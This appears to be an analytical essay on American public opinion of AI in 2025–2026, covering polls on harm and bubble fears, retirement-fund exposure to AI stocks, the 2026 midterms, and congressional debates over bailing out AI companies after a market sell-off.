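The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac polling reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Share prices rose over the same period, so public opinion of AI worsened even while AI was making many Americans richer.

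Most people also thought the technology was moving too fast. The figure was 63% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). It was 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But in a September poll, only half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Differences in wording, or in who answered, probably explain most of that gap.

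The reasons people give have little to do with investments. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, found that 69% agreed AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. The sponsor campaigns against the power of large technology companies, though the polling firm Morning Consult conducted the survey. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

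A Chapman University survey, described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. A fall in share prices would not remove these reasons for disliking AI, and a recession could strengthen fears about jobs.

### Fear of a crash

In a June 2026 poll of more than 4,100 people by Haystack News, a news platform, 55% said they were "very concerned" about an AI bubble (Wilkins, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*). Another 14.5% were somewhat concerned and 9.4% were not very concerned, which leaves about a fifth unaccounted for.

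Wilkins gives neither the exact question nor the way Haystack found its respondents. If 4,100 people had been a random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 4,100) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

But a news platform's poll usually counts whoever chooses to answer, and people who follow the news closely had read many warnings about a bubble. A large sample does not correct for that. The poll shows that many of Haystack's users were worried, but it is weak evidence about Americans in general.

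Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026) is smaller but much better documented. Between 22 December 2025 and 5 January 2026, the polling company asked 1,000 adults whether they expected the current boom in AI to continue or crash in 2026. Only 15% expected a crash. The question didn't mention share prices, so some respondents may have been predicting the spread of the technology.

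Both results could be accurate, since people can worry about something without expecting it soon, and opinion may have changed in six months. In February, soon after the Verasight survey, a majority told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI, and more people expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it. If prices collapsed, many Americans could feel that they had seen it coming. That might make them angrier with companies that had ignored the danger, or it might make the loss less of a shock.

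### Whom people might blame

No pollster seems to have published results on whom Americans would blame for an AI crash, or on whether they think the government should rescue AI companies. The closest evidence is about whom they already distrust.

In June 2026, 52% of voters saw large technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019, while 47% said the opposite, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). In the Morning Consult survey, 61% of voters thought such companies had too much influence in Washington, and 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to them. Voters could therefore easily blame both companies and politicians. Trump is more exposed to blame than his opponents, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in October, though few thought either party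 was better at dealing with it.

Distrust of "Big Tech" does not extend to every large company. Blue Rose Research's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), published by the campaign group Climate Power, asked 4,655 people in December 2025 what they thought of particular companies.

| Company | Favourable | Unfavourable | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Amazon | 76% | 21% | 3% |
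| Facebook | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| xAI | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 13% | 79% |

Google and Amazon, which make up a large part of the typical index fund and have spent heavily on data centres, were very popular. Companies that mainly develop AI were disliked or unknown. Anthropic has become much better known since then, partly because of its stock market listing, so its poll figures are probably out of date.

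In the Morning Consult survey, 44% of voters had no opinion of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His reputation after a crash would depend on what people then learned about him, as George Hudson's did.

There is more evidence on what people want companies to pay for. In *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 economic policies. It gave respondents a short argument for and against each one, then made them choose a side. Sixty-one policies had more supporters than opponents, and CSAIP reports strong support for making AI companies responsible for disruption they cause.

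But only 31 of the 48 policies that mentioned AI had majority support. Since nobody could answer "undecided", this implies that 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI had majority support. The two groups contain different policies, so mentioning AI may not have lowered support. Still, dislike of AI evidently doesn't make every measure against it popular.

All these polls came before the worst of the November sell-off. Asking people how they would react to a loss would not have helped much, as the earlier polls on investing Social Security money in shares showed.

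### Retirement savings as protection for AI companies

Retirement accounts may be part of the reason Congress has not regulated AI more strictly despite Americans' strong dislike of it, according to *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (Lee, 2026). If a court broke up Alphabet, or a law made it expensive to replace workers with AI, the companies' shares would fall, and so would the savings of the workers the policy was meant to protect. Workers would see the loss on their next statement, while the benefits would arrive slowly and be hard to see. Lee thinks no senator wants to explain to voters why their accounts fell by 15%, and that this reluctance protects AI companies without their having to pay for lobbying.

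Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a similar view. The institute's *Is the AI Bubble Too Big to Fail* quotes her as saying that America is "locked into" a future that depends on big technology companies.

Lee's 15% is large for most savers. The fall in the ten largest companies that would produce it is

required fall = 15% ÷ the ten companies' share of the account

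Someone with everything in an S&P 500 fund has 39% in the ten companies, whose shares would have to fall 38% for that person to lose 15%. The 30-year-old's target-date fund has 17.9% in them, so the required fall is 84%. The 65-year-old has only 9.9% in them and could not lose 15% even if all ten became worthless, unless other shares fell too. Lee writes that about 40 cents of every dollar paid into a target-date fund tracking the S&P 500 goes to these companies, but target-date funds usually hold bonds and foreign shares as well.

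A law or court case aimed at one company would affect savers even less. If it halved the value of a company that makes up 6% of the index, the S&P 500 saver would lose 3% and the 30-year-old about 1.4%. Share prices often move that much in a week for no obvious reason.

About four in ten adults own no shares and the poorer half of households owns very few, so many voters have little or nothing to lose if share prices fall. This weakens Lee's claim that the workers at risk of losing their jobs to AI are also the ones who depend most on their 401(k)s. Politicians still have reason to worry about a fall, because older Americans own a lot of shares and vote more often than the young.

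Polls suggest that voters' savings restrain them less than Lee's argument requires. *How Much of Your 401(k) Is Riding on the AI Trade* (FitzGerald, 2026) cites a CNBC survey in which 52% favoured pausing the development of advanced AI until Congress sets safety rules, and notes that many of these voters own index funds that are about half AI. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which a larger share, 69%, supported the more drastic step of making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund.

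If 69% of adults support this policy and 58% own shares, at least 27% of adults must do both. That means at least 47% of shareholders (27 ÷ 58) support it, even if everyone without shares does too. Applied to the five largest companies, the policy would take about 14.5% of the value of an S&P 500 fund (0.29 × 0.5), almost exactly the loss that Lee thinks senators fear.

Few respondents are likely to have done that calculation. Some may have judged correctly that they would gain more than they lost, because the richest tenth of households owns most of the stock and a public fund would belong to everyone. Others might change their minds after hearing an opponent say that the government was taking money from their 401(k). Lee's argument is about that kind of campaign, and an ordinary opinion poll can't test it.

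The House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the electricity grid upgrades they need. In the Senate it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. FitzGerald reports that Democrats blocked it because they wanted stronger rules, so fear of hurting retirement accounts was apparently not the obstacle. The vote is only a small test of whether that fear influences Congress, because the bill was mild enough that investors had little reason to worry. A better test would compare how members vote with how much their constituents have saved, which Lee does not attempt.

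To make savers less dependent on a few companies, she suggests expanding Social Security, requiring funds to explain their concentration in plain terms, or offering funds that give every company the same weight. The ten largest companies would make up 2% of an equally weighted S&P 500 fund. She notes that in 2025 the top ten accounted for nearly 41% of the index's value but only 32% of its earnings. Investors were therefore paying about 48% more for a dollar of those companies' earnings than for a dollar earned by the rest.

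### The same savers after a crash

Banner's history of market regulation suggests that people defend a market while they profit from it and stop when they lose money. This is compatible with Lee's argument if the protection she describes lasts only as long as the boom. While savers' accounts are rising, a senator whose vote might cut them by 15% has reason to fear savers' reaction. Once the accounts have lost half their value, few savers would notice a further 2% loss, and many would ask why nobody had acted earlier.

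The protection might not disappear completely, because most savers would still own the shares and could oppose any law that seemed likely to delay a recovery. Lee's logic even suggests that savers would want the government to rescue the companies, as many investors did in 1720.

Something similar happened after the crash of 1929. In 1935, Congress debated a bill to break up the electricity holding companies that had grown quickly in the 1920s. Shareholders had a real stake in the outcome, and the companies exploited this by warning them that the bill would destroy their savings. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, but a Senate investigation found that the companies had paid for many of them and forged some of the signatures. Congress still passed a slightly weaker version of the bill that summer.

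Banner also wrote mainly about securities laws, whereas Lee is concerned with competition, privacy and jobs. After the dot-com crash, Congress tightened the rules on company accounts but did not pass a broad law on what internet companies could do with people's data. A crash in AI shares could similarly lead to strict rules on how companies report their data-centre leases, but none on the technology itself.

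### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Voters went to the polls on 3 November, two days before the first large fall in share prices, so the Democratic victory was not a reaction to the sell-off.

Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Yet AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, the AI policy newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Most voters who dislike AI presumably cared more about something else, or saw no clear difference between the parties on AI.

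Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the election, Transformer found, while those favouring stricter safety rules did well. A month before the vote, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI industry money hurt candidates more than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Transformer's comparison can't establish that the money lost anyone a seat, because many candidates lost for other reasons in the Democratic landslide.

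The election result matters more for who will be in charge if prices fall further. In *‘Let Them Fail’*, Manríquez (2026) expects Maxine Waters of California to lead the House committee that oversees banks and markets. Six days before the election, Waters helped propose a resolution against rescuing AI companies.

### The argument over bailouts

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the resolution with Waters, and thirteen House Democrats backed it. Casar (2026) wants Congress to refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory help to companies facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and to support the Americans harmed by that trouble instead. The resolution cites the ten million homeowners who lost their homes after 2007 and the jobs lost after the dot-com crash, which the country did not recover until January 2005. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey,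 2026) reports that failing firms would go into bankruptcy and executives who had broken the law would face the consequences.

The resolution would not bind anyone, and it expires with the current Congress in January. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reported that Adam Schiff of California planned to introduce a similar one in the Senate. Semafor took his plan as a sign that Democrats expect the message to appeal to voters. Some conservatives like the message too. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urges Republicans to adopt the same position as a defence of free markets.

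The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, wants politicians to commit themselves before a crisis. Its report, Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges them to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. Acting early makes sense because opposition to bailouts can collapse quickly once markets are in danger, as it did in 2008, when the House rejected a bailout and approved one four days later.

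Other critics say the bailout has already started. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* points to government investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and faster government purchasing of AI. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a bill to speed up construction permits. "Subsidy" would be more accurate, since the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and the largest companies were reporting excellent profits for most of 2026. But subsidies can make a later rescue more likely, because a government that owns shares in a company loses money if it lets the company fail.

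AI companies say they don't want to be rescued. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, but withdrew the remark within hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not pay for companies' bad decisions. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout.

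These statements are weak evidence of what anyone would do in a crisis. A company that asked for help during a boom would frighten its investors, so it has a reason to refuse help in advance. Executives have also expressed doubts about the boom, but that doesn't mean they have a plan for its end. Altman had already said that August that investors were "overexcited", according to Gazetteer SF's *Too Big to Burst*. That November, Fortune (2025) asked a dozen executives at a technology conference whether the spending could last. Some called it a bubble, but few seemed worried.

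The case for government support is strongest for lenders, because their failure could do harm well beyond AI. Japan's experience in the 1990s suggests that a government too afraid of public anger to act can end up with a larger crisis. Jared Bernstein, Aneil Kovvali and Jeffery Zhang distinguish destructive bubbles from constructive ones and study how governments and financial institutions can limit the damage from the destructive kind, according to a summary in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

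Casar's resolution covers financial institutions as well as AI companies, and it would be hardest to follow where financial institutions are involved. If an insurer that owes retirees their annuities had lent too much to data centres, paying the retirees would count as support for harmed Americans, but the cheapest way to pay them might be to keep the insurer running.

The government can help a company without helping its shareholders. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, public money kept the factories open while the old shareholders lost almost everything. A similar rescue after an AI crash could protect workers and lenders but do nothing for people with index funds, who might then be angry about both their losses and the bailout.

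### If AI comes to seem less powerful

A crash could also reduce hostility to AI. People who fear that AI will take their jobs or escape human control might conclude from falling share prices that it is less powerful than they thought. Researchers use the term "AI winter" for periods such as the late 1980s, when disappointment with the technology led investors and governments to cut funding, and public interest faded.

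Doubts about AI technology and AI shares have risen together before. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) describes how pessimism spread in autumn 2025 after a study claimed that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return from AI and a new version of ChatGPT disappointed users. Within weeks, the Bank of England and the IMF were warning about a bubble. Hostility to AI persisted into the following March, when Quinnipiac found more people expecting harm from AI than a year earlier.

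Share prices are also a poor guide to what a technology can do. The internet kept spreading after the 2000 crash, and Chinese AI models seem to have gained users while Chinese AI shares collapsed. If AI continued to improve, workers would still have reason to fear for their jobs, and a recession would put more of them out of work.

A crash could therefore strengthen some complaints and weaken others. Neighbours would have less to protest about if companies stopped building data centres. Human extinction might seem a less urgent worry, and politicians might spend their time on hidden debts instead of safety tests. West (2026), of the AI Now Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the concentration of the AI industry could do serious economic damage whether or not a bubble burst. Senators might be less willing to hear that argument if they wanted to discuss only the bubble.
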